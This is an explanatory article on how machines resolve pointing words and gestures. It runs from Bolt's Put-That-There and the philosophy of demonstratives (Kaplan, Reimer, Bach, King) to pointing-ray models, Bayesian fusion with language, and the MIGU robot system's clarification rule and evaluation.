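# How robots and computer-use agents work out what people point at

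## Pointing words, pointing gestures and the first system to combine them

Deixis is reference that depends on the situation in which someone speaks. Someone who says "put that there" relies on a hand, a glance or a mouse pointer to show what to move and where. Listeners usually follow such a request easily in person but cannot over the telephone. Engineers have worked since about 1970 on machines that can follow such requests, first with graphics displays and later with robots. The same problem now comes up for computer-use agents, AI systems that operate software by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes.

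Linguists call "this", "that", "here" and "there" demonstratives. Every language probably has such words, according to a review by Diessel and Coventry (2020), *Demonstratives in Spatial Language and Social Interaction*. All 150 languages in their sample have at least two words for places at different distances, like "here" and "there", and 66 have three.

Many other words also change reference with the situation, but most of them follow a rule. "Tomorrow" means the day after the day of speaking, whatever the speaker has in mind, and "I" means the speaker. "That" has no such rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* describes the philosopher David Kaplan's view that what "that" refers to depends on the speaker's pointing gesture or on the speaker's intention to refer to a particular object. Philosophers disagree about which of the two determines the reference.

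The running example is a robot at a table with two similar cups and an empty tray. A person across the table says "put that there", pointing toward the cups and then toward the tray. The referent of an expression is the thing or place it picks out, and the target is the referent the speaker intended. Suppose the person wants the left-hand cup but points a little too far to the right. The left-hand cup is still the target, even though one can argue over which cup "that" refers to, so the robot makes a mistake if it lifts the other one.

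### What the listener has to settle

Before moving anything, the robot has to decide which gesture goes with which word, and people do not reliably point at the moment they say "that". Schmauks (1987), in *Natural and Simulated Pointing*, encountered this problem while working on XTRA, a dialogue system at the University of Saarbrücken that helped people fill in a tax form on a screen. Users typed a sentence and clicked on the form. In one of her examples, "What is this sum above the last entry?", the click belongs to "this sum" but comes at the end, right after "the last entry". Hayes had proposed that people point at things in the order they mention them, and Schmauks was willing to use that as a rule of thumb until somebody tested it. The rule would be enough for the cups and the tray, provided the person points twice. If the person only glances at the cup and then points at the tray,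 a robot that watches only hands has one gesture to match with two words.

A common way to find the target of a gesture is to extend a straight line from the body into the scene (a pointing ray), or a region that widens around that line (a pointing cone), and see what lies in its path. The path often contains several objects. Schmauks lists the difficult cases as objects next to, behind or inside one another. Speakers normally resolve the ambiguity by adding a description. On this table, "that tray" would identify the target, but "that cup" could mean either cup. Touching the cup would help more, because Schmauks regards pointing with contact as much more precise than pointing at a distance.

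Even a perfectly measured gesture does not show what kind of thing the speaker means. A finger aimed at a cup may indicate the cup, its handle, or the spot where it stands. In Schmauks's example, the same gesture at a moving car can accompany a remark about its colour or its speed. The XTRA team found a similar problem with pointing at a tax form. Kobsa, Allgayer and colleagues (1986), in *Combining Deictic Gestures and Natural Language for Referent Identification*, distinguish the region a user points at from the region the user means. The two may coincide, or the user may point at a small box and mean the larger block that contains it. The user may also point just beside the intended region, either carelessly or to avoid covering the figures written there. A system that always selects whatever lies under the pointer will get this last case wrong.

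The robot must also work out how large a place the person means. "There" might mean anywhere on the tray, the middle of it, or one corner. Diessel and Coventry show how widely such words can range, from "here on my leg" through "here in London" to "here on this planet". People can show size with their hands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* gives the example of "yea big", said with the hands two feet apart. A single pointing finger doesn't show where the place ends, but the precision of the gesture is a weaker clue to its size. Kobsa and colleagues noticed that most of their subjects pointed more vaguely at larger regions with more parts, so they let XTRA's users choose among several degrees of precision. The size of the place also determines how accurate the robot needs to be. An error of a few centimetres doesn't matter if the whole tray will do,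 but it matters a good deal if the person wants the cup on a particular corner.

*A conceptual framework for the study of demonstrative reference* describes human listeners as combining the speaker's words and gestures with the common ground they assume they share with the speaker. For example, a listener who has watched the speaker drink from the left-hand cup hardly needs a pointing gesture to know which cup the speaker means.

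### Put-That-There

The best-known early machine to act on such a request was named after the phrase. *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) describes a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a seated user moved coloured shapes around a wall-sized screen by talking and pointing. Schmauks lists three earlier programs that combined language with some form of pointing, so the system's reputation as the first to combine speech with gesture needs some qualification. In SCHOLAR (1970), users indicated regions of a map; in a 1979 system by Woods, they indicated parts of a diagram of a sentence's grammar; and in NLG, also from 1979, they touched the screen while giving commands to draw shapes. Bolt's system stands out because the user pointed by aiming an arm at a screen about eight feet away while speaking in connected phrases.

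Two pieces of commercial equipment made this possible. The first was a position sensor. The user wore a three-quarter-inch plastic cube on a watchband, and it held three coils set at right angles to each other. A larger cube nearby radiated a magnetic field, and the system used the signals in the coils to work out the position and orientation of the wrist. The second was a speech recogniser from the Nippon Electric Company with a vocabulary of 120 words. It accepted connected speech, so the user did not have to pause between words, but each sentence could contain at most five words or "utterances", as in "Create a blue square there".

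A request to move something went roughly as follows:

1. The user pointed at the screen, and a small white "x" appeared where the system took the arm to be aimed. The "x" followed the arm continuously.
2. The user said "put that" with the "x" on a shape. The program read the position of the "x" and took the shape at that position as the thing to move.
3. The shape's colour faded briefly, so the user could see that the system had picked it up.
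4. The user moved the arm and said "there". The program read the position again and redrew the shape at the new spot.

Bolt explains that "there" functions as a "when". Like a button press, the word marks the instant at which the program should read the coordinates. The user could say "create a blue square", hesitate, and then add "there", because the program waited for the missing value. This fixed rule for pairing words with gestures worked because the user could watch the "x" and wait to say "there" until the "x" was in the right place.

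The rule let a user say "move that" without knowing what the item was or what anyone called it. The user could also say "there" without naming a landmark. A description such as "to the right of the green square" requires a green square, and an empty stretch of screen, like an empty tray, may contain nothing to describe a position by.

Bolt presented the system as a demonstration. The paper includes no user trials and no count of how often the system moved the wrong shape, so it provides evidence that the combination could work but little evidence of how well it worked.

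Schmandt and Hulteen (1982), the two programmers behind the demonstration, assumed that speech recognition would never be fully accurate. In *The Intelligent Voice-Interactive Interface*, they described a version that could recover from what it missed. Users now managed ships on a map of the Caribbean. The program compared the words it had recognised with a template for each command to find what was missing. If it had recognised only "move", it checked whether the user had stretched an arm toward the screen at about that time, and if so used the gesture to identify the ship. It also checked its record of the ships on the map and guessed what the user intended. If it recognised "blue oil tanker" when no such ship existed, it treated this as a request to create one.

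When these sources were not enough, the program asked the user a question that depended on what was missing. It asked "what object" when it had a command but nothing to apply it to, and "which one" when it had more than one candidate, for example because the user had named a type of ship and there were several on the map. If it had a ship but no action, it asked "what command?". Schmandt and Hulteen thought people would tolerate a faulty recogniser more readily if its questions showed partial understanding than if it kept saying "please repeat that". The program also outlined the ship it had chosen, and the user could abort the command if it was the wrong one.

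These are early forms of confirmation, in which a system checks its chosen target with the person by asking, showing or pointing back. Schmandt and Hulteen gave no figures for how much the questions or the outlines helped. In their examples, the program asked because words were missing or because a description fitted several ships. It treated the direction of the arm as a single point on the screen, with no margin of error. Neither MIT paper describes anything like what later work calls a belief, a set of probabilities over the candidate targets.

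### What the display gave away for free

Bolt remarked that in his simple graphics world, an object's position was enough to identify it. The program had drawn every shape itself, so it had a complete list of them with their colours, sizes and coordinates, and could look up the referent from a position on the screen. The screen was also flat, and as Schmauks points out, nothing on a flat surface lies behind anything else.

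I suspect the white "x" mattered just as much.

It showed users where the system registered their pointing, so they could correct their aim before they spoke. A sensor error of several inches would therefore have done little harm. If the wrong shape still moved, the user could move it back with another sentence.

The robot at the table has no list of cups, so it has to find them in a camera image, work out how far away they are, and keep track of which is which when an arm passes in front of two similar ones. Unless the person wears a sensor, it also has to estimate from images where the arm is pointing. No "x" appears on the table, so the person cannot tell that the robot has misjudged the direction until it reaches for something. The place on the tray is harder to identify than a cup in one respect, because it is not an object that a detector could find. Mistakes are also harder to undo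 when the robot is moving a full cup instead of a blue square on a screen.

Two kinds of AI model now do parts of this work. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, boxes or coordinates, so a robot's software can send it a camera image with a question about the cup and get a location back. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces robot movements, so the arm's movement may be the only sign of which cup the model selected. Visual grounding means finding the region or coordinates in an image that an expression refers to.

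### What a computer-use agent receives

Like Bolt's system, a computer-use agent works on a display, but it lacks Bolt's advantage because other people wrote the software on the screen. It mostly gets a picture. *Computer use tool*, the AI company Anthropic's documentation for letting its Claude models operate a desktop, describes a cycle in which the model receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as a left click at 512 pixels across and 742 down. The developer's program carries out the click and sends back the result, usually with a new screenshot. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes much the same loop. The developer sends a task in plain language, runs the actions that come back, and returns the updated screen.

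Some agents also get an accessibility tree, the structured list of on-screen controls that an operating system or browser provides to screen readers. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* supplies one for web pages, alongside screenshots. Anthropic writes in *Build production agents with computer use* that the agent can then act on a specific field or button instead of a position, and that this is more reliable than using pixels alone, but the announcement includes no measurements. The tree provides part of what Bolt's program had, a list of the things on the screen, but doesn't identify which one the user means.

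The position of the user's pointer would be the obvious clue to what a user means by "this", and the documentation for Anthropic's desktop tool is easy to misread as saying the model can get it. The tool does include a command that reports the cursor's position, which the model learns only if it calls that command. But the environment Anthropic describes is a virtual desktop set apart for the agent, so the cursor is the agent's own and sits wherever the agent last left it. Even on a desktop shared with a person, the command would report where the cursor was at the time of the call, which could be well after the person said "this", whereas Bolt's program recorded where the person was pointing when the word was spoken.

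On a screen, "pointing" can mean a user indicating a target or an agent clicking on one. When a user with two windows open says "close this window", the position of the user's pointer is evidence of which window they mean. An agent's click, by contrast, carries out a choice the agent has already made. An instruction such as "click the Save button" requires visual grounding and an accurate click, but no deixis, because the words alone identify the button. An agent that clicks accurately could still have no way to tell which window "this" means unless it receives the user's pointer position along with the words, which products like Google's AI-enabled pointer set out to provide.

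## What settles which thing "that" refers to

Suppose the person who wants the left-hand cup but points too far to the right says "pass me that", and the listener passes the right-hand cup. Who made the mistake depends on which cup "that" refers to. If it refers to the right-hand cup, the listener understood the words and the speaker asked for the wrong cup. If it refers to the left-hand cup, the speaker asked for the cup they wanted and the listener misunderstood.

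The dispute extends beyond "this" and "that". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people can use "he" and "her" in the same way, for example by pointing at John and saying "He was born in Detroit".

### The picture on Kaplan's wall

The best-known test case comes from David Kaplan's *Dthat* (1978), which he first gave as a talk in 1970. Kaplan imagines pointing behind him, without looking, at the place on his wall where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung. He says that it is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. But someone has replaced it with a picture of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president. The puzzle is whether "that" refers to the picture Kaplan had in mind or the one he pointed at.

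Kaplan's answer was that the word referred to the picture of Agnew, so what he had said was false. A competent onlooker could not naturally have taken his words and gesture any other way, even though he was thinking of Carnap. His mistake was about what hung on the wall, not his choice of words, and it kept him from saying what he meant.

The title is a word Kaplan coined, pronounced as one syllable, for "that" when an accompanying demonstration, usually a pointing gesture, supplies the referent. Like a description, the same gesture can pick out different things in different circumstances, and it would have picked out Carnap's picture if nobody had made the switch. Gestures and descriptions differ in how they affect whether the statement would have been true in other circumstances. Kaplan treats what an utterance expresses as a function that gives a truth value for each possible world. With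 "the picture behind me", the truth value in each world depends on whichever picture hangs there in that world. With "that" and a gesture, the picture is fixed by the world where the speaker is talking, and the truth value in every world depends on that same picture. The gesture therefore selects the subject of the statement without becoming part of what the speaker states.

Kaplan thought the speaker's intention was relevant. The prankster who switched the pictures would know which one the speaker had in mind, so communication can succeed even though the speaker has said something else. A hearer can also understand the speaker's words without understanding what the speaker meant.

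### The case for the gesture

Reimer (1991), in *Demonstratives, Demonstrations, and Demonstrata*, defends Kaplan's original answer with a more everyday example. She goes back to a shared office for her keys and sees them on the desk next to her officemate's. She reaches for them, grabs the wrong set and says "These are mine". The officemate can correctly reply, "No, you're wrong. Those are not your keys; they're mine." It would be absurd for Reimer to insist that she had never said the officemate's keys were hers, yet this would be true if "these" had referred to the keys she had in mind.

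This is good evidence because it rests on what people would accept as a correction, not only on a philosopher's feeling about what a word refers to. The speaker also grabs the keys, so there is no doubt about which ones the speaker has singled out, whereas pointing from a distance is often much less definite.

Kaplan had already noticed that pointing is imprecise. A casual wave of the hand is enough if the intended thing lies roughly where the speaker pointed. When Kaplan points at his son and says that he loves him, the gesture also takes in the boy's jacket, a button on the jacket, the book the boy is holding and the dog standing behind him. The statement is not false just because Kaplan doesn't love the jacket. He concluded that the speaker's intention can, within limits, settle what an imprecise gesture leaves open.

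A simple gesture view, on which "that" refers to the first object in line with the finger, cannot account for this. Reimer tentatively suggests separating gesturing at something from demonstrating it. A speaker may gesture at a dog and its coat at once, but demonstrates only the dog if they meant to point at the dog. She also allows demonstrations without a gesture, as in "That noise is driving me crazy". "Demonstration" then covers much more than pointing with a finger, and Reimer leaves its analysis to another paper.

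Reimer is not sure that the speaker's intention can always settle even this limited question. In a note she imagines someone who points at her dog Fido and says "That is Fido", while privately intending to point only at his coat. If that intention settled what "that" referred to, the statement would be false, because the coat is not Fido, but Reimer thinks most people would call it true.

### The case for the speaker's intention

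By the time Reimer wrote, Kaplan had changed his mind. In "Afterthoughts" (1989) he held that the referent depends on the speaker's "directing intention", the intention to point at something the speaker perceives and has focused on. In his view, the gesture only makes this intention visible. It helps the hearer, as speaking slowly and loudly does, but does not affect what the word refers to.

The view is most attractive when the speaker's aim is slightly off. Reimer describes a park with several dogs, where a speaker watching Fido says "That dog is Fido" but points a little toward another dog, Spot. On Kaplan's later view, the speaker has said something true about Fido and pointed badly. Likewise, the person who wants the left-hand cup has asked for that cup. The casual wave and the boy's jacket cause no trouble either, because on this view the speaker's intention determines what "that" refers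 to.

The picture example is harder. Kaplan was not looking at the wall, so he had not focused on either picture. By his own definition he had no directing intention, so the later view gives no answer. Widening the definition to include things the speaker cannot see would be worse, because "that" would then refer to Carnap's picture and the statement would be true. Kaplan called such cases complex and atypical. Reimer replied that they are the natural test, because in ordinary cases the speaker points at the intended thing and both views give the same result.

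Bach (1992), in *Paving the Road to Reference*, defends the intention view by specifying which intention counts. A speaker who refers to something intends the audience to identify it by thinking of it in a particular way, and this intention succeeds only if the audience recognises it. Having a thing in mind and wanting to talk about it is not enough. Kaplan had Carnap's picture in mind, but he expected his audience to think of "the picture he is pointing to behind him", and Agnew's picture fits that description. Reimer intended her officemate to think of the keys as the ones she had grabbed. She could not have expected him to identify them as her keys, because that was what she was trying to tell him.

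In Reimer's other counterexample to Kaplan, the speaker in the park is about to point at Fido and says "That dog is Fido", but she is suddenly paralyzed and can't move her hand or eyes. She has a directing intention, so on Kaplan's later view she has referred to Fido. Reimer thinks she has referred to nothing, just as "the spotted dog" refers to nothing when no dog has spots. Bach agrees, but for a different reason. The speaker wanted her audience to think of the dog she was pointing at, and there was no such dog. If Fido had been the only dog in the park, or if she and her audience had just been talking about him, "that dog" would have referred to him without a gesture.

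So Bach and Reimer reach the same verdict on all three of her cases, and those cases cannot decide between them. They still disagree about the explanation. Bach's advantage is that one account covers things people point at, things they have just mentioned and things nobody could miss. His account is weaker on how to choose among a speaker's intentions. Kaplan also intended to refer to Carnap's picture, and Bach may favour the other intention because it gives the expected answer. A later defence of the intention view, *Proximal intentions intentionalism*, objects that simply declaring one of the speaker's intentions decisive is ad hoc. It calls for a general theory that predicts which intention determines the reference, and looks for one in how a speaker's intentions build on each other. Kaplan meant to refer to Carnap's picture by referring to the picture behind him, so the intention about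 the picture behind him is closer to the act.

### What a reasonable hearer would make of it

If the audience matters this much, the speaker's intention may not be needed to settle the referent. Howard Wettstein argued in 1984 that the referent depends on the cues a speaker gives and how a competent, attentive hearer would interpret them. Gauker (2008), in *Zero tolerance for pragmatics*, goes further and holds that the speaker's intention never helps to fix the context in which a sentence has its meaning. On his theory, the referent is the object that "adequately and best" satisfies certain criteria of accessibility. An object can be accessible to a hearer because it lies where the speaker points.

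The theory then explains the picture case without sorting the speaker's intentions, since anyone in the room would follow the arm to the wall and find Agnew. It also gives a sensible result for the paralysed speaker, because with several dogs in view and no gesture, no dog is a better candidate than the rest. It also explains why the man who privately means Fido's coat still says something true, since no hearer would think of the coat.

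Gauker also has arguments against the intention view that do not depend on examples. In *Against the Speaker-intention Theory of Demonstratives*, he calls the view question-begging because it appeals to an intention that the word refer to something, when reference was the thing to explain. He also considers it psychologically implausible. Finally, he objects that people can think "that is odd" without saying anything, and that they do not first form an intention about what "that" will refer to in the thought. Bach can at least partly answer the charge of circularity, because he describes the intention in terms of what the audience should think of.

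The prankster is a problem for the view that the hearer's understanding settles what "that" refers to. Suppose he is the only hearer. He knows that Kaplan means Carnap's picture, so on this view "that" should refer to it. Kaplan thought that he himself would still have failed to say what he intended, even though the prankster would understand it. A defender of the view therefore has to specify a hearer who ignores such private knowledge. The referent is then whatever this idealised listener would choose, which may differ from what the listener in the room correctly understands.

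Some of the disagreement may come from using one word for two different things. Witek, writing about careless pointing, separates what a speaker intends from what the speaker is publicly responsible for. The officemate was entitled to hold Reimer to a claim about his keys, whatever she had in mind, but her intention is more useful to a friend who wants to help her find her own keys.

### Requiring both

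The conventional meaning of "that" does not give it a referent. On Jeffrey King's coordination account, the speaker must also intend an object as the referent, and a competent, attentive and reasonable hearer who knows the common ground of the conversation must be able to recognize that intention. The prankster's secret is not part of the common ground, so it does not affect what this hearer could recognize.

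This account gives a third answer about the cups. The speaker intends the left-hand cup, but a reasonable hearer would follow the finger to the right-hand one. Neither cup meets both conditions, so "that" has no referent. The request therefore fails, and a listener who passes the right-hand cup has not misunderstood a successful request. The two people still have to settle which cup is meant. If the listener had just watched the speaker drink from the left-hand cup, the request could have succeeded despite the poor aim.

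In the picture case, what "that" refers to again depends on which intention King counts. The intention to refer to Carnap's picture fails the hearer's condition, which leaves "that" without a referent, while the intention to refer to the picture behind the speaker meets the condition, so "that" refers to Agnew's. The coordination account therefore needs a ranking of intentions as much as Bach's does. Fido's coat is also a difficulty for King, because the speaker intends to refer to the coat and no reasonable hearer could know this. On King's account the speaker should have referred to nothing, but Reimer judged that he had said something true about the dog. King could reject that judgement and say that the hearer only thinks the speaker has referred to the dog. This seems acceptable, given how peculiar the speaker's intention is.

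### Pointing at one thing to mean another

*Indexicality and Deixis* (Nunberg, 1993) studies cases in which a speaker deliberately points at something other than the referent. For example, a shopkeeper points at a single sample plate and says "These are over at the warehouse". "These" must refer to the stock the sample represents, because the sample itself is on the shelf, and the plural fits the stock better than a single plate. Philosophers call this deferred reference. Nunberg calls the thing pointed at the index, and the hearer has to find a relation that leads from the index to the referent.

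He connects this with a broader point about such words, which is that their meaning helps the hearer find the referent but is not part of what the speaker says. "You" means roughly "the addressee of the utterance", yet "Oh, it's you" does not say the same thing as "Oh, it's the addressee of this utterance". With the plate, the hearer follows the gesture to the sample and then has to work out from it what the speaker is referring to.

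A line drawn from the finger stops at the sample, so a gesture view needs another rule to get from the sample to the stock. Kaplan's directing intention also reaches only the sample, because it concerns something the speaker perceives and the stock is out of sight. Bach's view handles the case more easily, because the shopkeeper can expect a customer to think of "the plates this is a sample of". Views that start from the hearer also handle it more easily, provided the customer knows what samples are for; somebody who had never been in a shop might think "that" meant the sample itself.

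### Whole, part or kind

W. V. Quine raised a more radical doubt in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at an attached part and at a stage. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one only after working out which expression means "the same", and the evidence for that is open to the same doubt. Quine concluded that no amount of observed behaviour would rule out all but one translation.

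The case of Kaplan's son and his jacket is a much milder version. The father and his listener share a language and many assumptions about what people love, and the alternatives are ordinary objects that another word could rule out. Reimer points out that the noun in "that dog" rules out some of them, such as a coat. But a noun can still leave open whether the speaker means one object or its kind. A customer who points at a cup in a shop window and says "I'll take that cup" will usually accept an identical one from the back of the shop, while someone who asks for their favourite cup at home would probably refuse an identical one.

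## Models that combine a gesture with words

A robot asked to pass a cup has to find the one the person wants, even if the word "that" strictly refers to a different cup. The gesture and the words are both evidence about the target, and often neither is enough alone. Most models turn the gesture into a line, score each object by how close it is to that line, and combine this score with another for how well the object fits the words.

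### Where to draw the line

Systems commonly draw the pointing ray from the eye through the fingertip, from the shoulder through the wrist, from the elbow through the wrist, or along the index finger. The choice matters even when the arm is straight, because the eye is above the shoulder. If the shoulder is 25 cm below the eye and the fingertip is 70 cm in front, a line from the eye through the fingertip and a line from the shoulder through the fingertip are roughly 35 cm apart one metre beyond the fingertip.

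In *Visual recognition of pointing gestures for human–robot interaction*, Nickel and Stiefelhagen (2006) asked 12 people to point at eight marked objects in a room and recorded 129 gestures with a stereo camera. The line from head to hand missed the target by 25° on average but still identified the right object 90% of the time, since there were only eight to choose from. The line along the forearm missed by 39° on average and identified the right object 73% of the time. Nickel and Stiefelhagen mainly blamed measurement error, because the forearm's measured direction varied strongly while the hand was held still, whereas the head's position was fairly stable.

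In *Recognition and Estimation of Human Finger Pointing with an RGB Camera*, Bamani, Nissinman and colleagues (2023) avoided most of that measurement error by using motion capture to track reflective markers on people's glasses, fingers and forearms. Seven people pointed at a target while standing, sitting and crouching. On average, a line from the eyes through the finger missed the target by 158 mm, a line along the finger by 333 mm, and a line along the forearm by 492 mm. The forearm therefore seems a poor guide even when the measurement is good. But the comparison favours the eye-to-finger line, because the experimenters told people to look at the target. Bamani and colleagues still based their robot's software on the index finger, because people may only glance at what they point at, and using the eye-to-finger line would require a clear camera view of both head and hand.

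Other studies rank the lines differently. Kranstedt, Lücking and colleagues (2006) tracked seated people pointing at the parts of a toy airplane on a table in *Measuring and Reconstructing Pointing in Visual Contexts*. They found no reason to prefer the eye-to-finger line over the finger's own direction, and suspected that the best line lies somewhere between the two. *Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses the line from shoulder to wrist. He, Tellex and Liu (2026) compared several pairs of body parts in *LEGS-POMDP* and also found that the shoulder and wrist were the best single pair. No line is best in every setting, and a designer may reasonably pick the one whose body parts the camera can see.

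### From a line to a likelihood

A ray rarely passes exactly through the target, so a robot that accepts only what the ray hits will often find nothing. A pointing cone allows for some error. One that opens 7.5° to each side has a radius of about 26 cm at a distance of 2 m. That would include both cups on the table, and a plain cone gives the robot no way to choose between them.

*That and There* (2019) tested how people interpret a robot arm's pointing, and its results cast doubt on the idea that one cone suits every situation. Kranstedt and colleagues found something similar in human pointing. The points where their participants' rays met the table formed a cloud around the intended part, and the clouds grew wider and longer with distance.

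A model can replace the cone's sharp edge with a likelihood that falls gradually with distance from the ray. For each object, the likelihood is the probability of seeing this gesture if that object were the target. A common choice is the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, which gives an object at distance *s* from the ray a score proportional to exp(−*s*²/2σ²). The spread σ represents how far off people's pointing usually is. An object one σ from the ray scores 61% as much as an object on the ray, and one two σ away scores 14% as much.

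The experiments on human pointing cast doubt on using a bell curve centred on the ray, because they suggest that people may not miss equally to either side. *Context Aware Robot Navigation using Interactively Built Semantic Maps* (2017) corrects for consistent errors by subtracting the average horizontal and vertical miss in earlier gestures. It then measures how far each object is from the corrected ray, relative to the usual scatter, and treats the gesture as ambiguous when objects are too close together to tell apart.

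### Adding the words

Whitney, Eldon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting Multimodal Referring Expressions in Real Time*, combined a likelihood of this kind with speech. Their program had a list of 16 words, such as "spoon" and "shiny", and a probability that a person would use each word for each object. The list included "bull" because the speech recogniser sometimes transcribed "bowl" that way. The program applied Bayes' rule 14 times a second, multiplying its previous probability for each object by the probability of the words and the likelihoods for the two forearms. If the arm pointed far away from every object, the program ignored it, so movements such as scratching one's nose did not affect the result.

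Whitney and colleagues set σ by hand to one radian, or 57°, so that a passing swing of the arm would not distort the belief. With a single update, an object on the ray therefore gains only about 5% over an object 0.3 radians to the side. But if the arm stays still for two seconds, 28 updates raise the odds to about 3.5 to 1 in favor of the object on the ray. The large σ partly makes up for treating nearly identical camera frames as separate evidence.

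Multiplication lets one source heavily outweigh the other. If someone asks for the red cup while pointing mostly at a blue one, the gesture might give the blue cup 90% and the words 1%. Multiplying leaves the blue cup with about 8%. *I see what you mean* (2025) describes an alternative used by Kennington and Schlangen, who ran separate models for language, gaze and pointing and interpolated between their predictions. A simple average would give the blue cup about 46%. Averaging is safer if the speech recogniser may have misheard "blue" as "red", but it loses much of the information in a clear description.

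A third approach is to have a trained model combine the gesture with the words. *GIVE* (2026) extends a ray from the index finger into the workspace and gives it to a VLA as a visual cue. The designers don't have to choose a σ or change the VLA's token vocabulary. However, the VLA outputs a movement rather than a set of probabilities, so the robot has no obvious basis for deciding when to ask.

### MIGU step by step

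Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026), in *MIGU*, describe a system that keeps the gesture and the words separate until the last step. It works roughly as follows:

1. A camera that also measures depth watches the hand. The program waits until the index finger is fairly straight and the fingertip has almost stopped, and takes the finger's direction as the pointing ray.
2. A speech recogniser transcribes the request. A VLM, GPT-5.6 Sol, receives the request and the image, draws boxes around the objects or regions that might be meant, and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1.
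3. A second model traces the outline of whatever is in each box, and the depth measurements turn the outline into a set of points in space.
4. The program calculates the gesture's likelihood for each point and multiplies it by the VLM's confidence in the candidate. Each candidate keeps the score of its best point.
5. It divides the scores by their total, so that they add up to one. The result is the belief.

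Because the method uses points, the same calculation works for "there". A tray is one candidate with many points, and the best one shows which part of the tray the person pointed at. In the tabletop version, a language model first checks whether the request contains two pointing references, as "put that there" does, and if so runs the procedure for each.

The spread comes from research on eyesight. Lu and colleagues assume that people's errors in judging a target's direction have a standard deviation of 0.044 radians (2.5°), and that their errors in judging its distance have a standard deviation of 4%. They work out how far such errors would turn a finger aimed at the target, and add an allowance for errors in measuring the hand. The camera doesn't need to see the person's eyes, because the model uses an average offset between eye and hand.

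For a cup 2 m from the eyes, these figures amount to 8.8 cm sideways and 8 cm in depth. The depth error matters when someone points from the hip, but not when the finger lies directly between the eye and the cup, since a nearer or farther cup would then be in the same direction. Because the two figures are almost equal, the model in effect surrounds each candidate with a nearly round zone of uncertainty that grows in proportion to the candidate's distance from the eyes.

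In a simplified example, a person points towards two cups and asks for "that big cup". The example treats each cup as a single point 2 m away and ignores errors in measuring the hand. The pointing ray passes 5 cm from cup A, on the left, and 15 cm from cup B, on the right. The VLM estimates that B is slightly bigger.

| | Cup A | Cup B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the ray | 5 cm | 15 cm |
| Gesture score, with σ = 8.8 cm | 0.85 | 0.23 |
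| VLM confidence | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Belief | 61% | 39% |

The gesture favours A by about 3.6 to 1, which outweighs the VLM's preference for B. But the result depends heavily on σ. If the true spread were twice as large, the gesture would favour A by only 1.4 to 1, and B would lead with 63%. The true spread may well be larger, because 0.044 radians describes how accurately people locate things by eye, and they may point less accurately than they see. Bamani and colleagues measured an average miss of 33.3 cm for the finger's direction, much larger than 8.8 cm, though their figure covers a range of distances.

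### When a question is worth asking

The MIT program of 1982 asked "which one" when a description fitted more than one ship. MIGU can also take into account how likely each candidate is and how much trouble a question would cause. It compares the expected value of acting at once with that of asking one yes-or-no question first.

The expected value of acting at once is the probability the robot assigns to the most likely object, multiplied by the value of success. With the two cups, that is 61% of the value of success. A correct answer to a question that distinguishes the cups makes success certain, which adds the remaining 39%. The robot should ask if the delay and annoyance would offset less than that 39%.

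With more than two candidates, the gain from a question equals the belief in the most likely candidate that it separates from the leader. If the beliefs for three cups are 50%, 30% and 20%, a question that separates the first cup from the other two adds 30 percentage points, while one that separates the third adds only 20. MIGU chooses its question from a fixed list of attributes such as colour, size, shape and relative position. The VLM judges which candidates have each attribute, and the program skips attributes the person has already mentioned.

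In one of the robot tasks, someone asked for a bottle, and the two most likely candidates had probabilities of 54% and 41%. MIGU keeps the fewest candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, so it kept only these two and rescaled them to about 57% and 43%. Asking a question was then worthwhile if the penalty for asking was less than 43% of the reward for success, and the robot asked.

With this shortcut, if one candidate reaches 90%, no others remain and the robot will never ask, even if a mistake would do serious harm. The rule also counts a mistake as worth zero, the same as doing nothing. For a robot carrying a full cup, a mistake could be much worse than doing nothing. If a mistake did as much harm as success does good, the question about the two cups would be worth asking even if asking took away up to 78% of the value of success, instead of 39%.

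Whitney and colleagues used a simpler rule, under which the robot handed over an object once the estimated probability that the person wanted it passed 70%. This rule is easier to set up, but it uses the same threshold for a spoon as for a full cup of coffee.

### How well MIGU did

Lu and colleagues collected 100 real scenes, each with a spoken request, a pointing gesture and a marked target between 0.2 and 3 m away. Some scenes had ambiguous words, some ambiguous gestures and some both. The researchers then removed or replaced one part of the system at a time. The Brier score in the last column measures how far the system's belief was from the truth, so lower is better.

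| Version | Correct target | Target in top two | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83% | 95% | 0.25 |
| Without semantics (gesture only) | 51% | 76% | 0.49 |
| Without geometry (words and image only) | 46% | 64% | 0.57 |
| *Gesture model replaced by:* | | | |
| Distance from the ray | 76% | 89% | 0.40 |
| Angle from the ray, σ = 1 radian | 58% | 83% | 0.51 |
| Equal score within 20 cm of the ray | 74% | 90% | 0.36 |
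| *VLM's boxes and confidences replaced by:* | | | |
| A separate object detector, with queries from the VLM | 60% | 76% | 0.47 |
| VLM choosing among marked regions | 77% | 85% | 0.41 |
| VLM choosing from a grid over the image | 40% | 45% | 1.02 |
| VLM refining its proposals in rounds | 42% | 49% | 0.93 |

The clearest result is that using gesture and words together beats using either alone by more than 30 points. Much of this gain doesn't depend on the careful geometry, since accepting everything within 20 cm of the ray, which is hardly more refined than a cone, still found 74% of the targets. With 100 scenes, a gap of seven or nine points is suggestive at best. The detailed model has a clearer advantage in the Brier score, which matters because the rule for asking uses the probabilities as well as the top candidate.

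The version with σ = 1 radian is the gesture model from Whitney and colleagues, but its 58% is not a fair measure of their system. They applied the model 14 times a second and accumulated the evidence, whereas MIGU's formula uses one observed direction. At 2 m, a single update with that spread would barely distinguish cup A from cup B.

Adding a bad score for the words can make the system less accurate. It found 51% of the targets from the gesture alone, but only 40% with the grid and 42% with the repeated proposals.

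MIGU also found more targets than any of the seven other systems that Lu and colleagues ran on these scenes, including LEGS-POMDP. Lu and colleagues designed the benchmark, so a test on somebody else's scenes would be stronger evidence.

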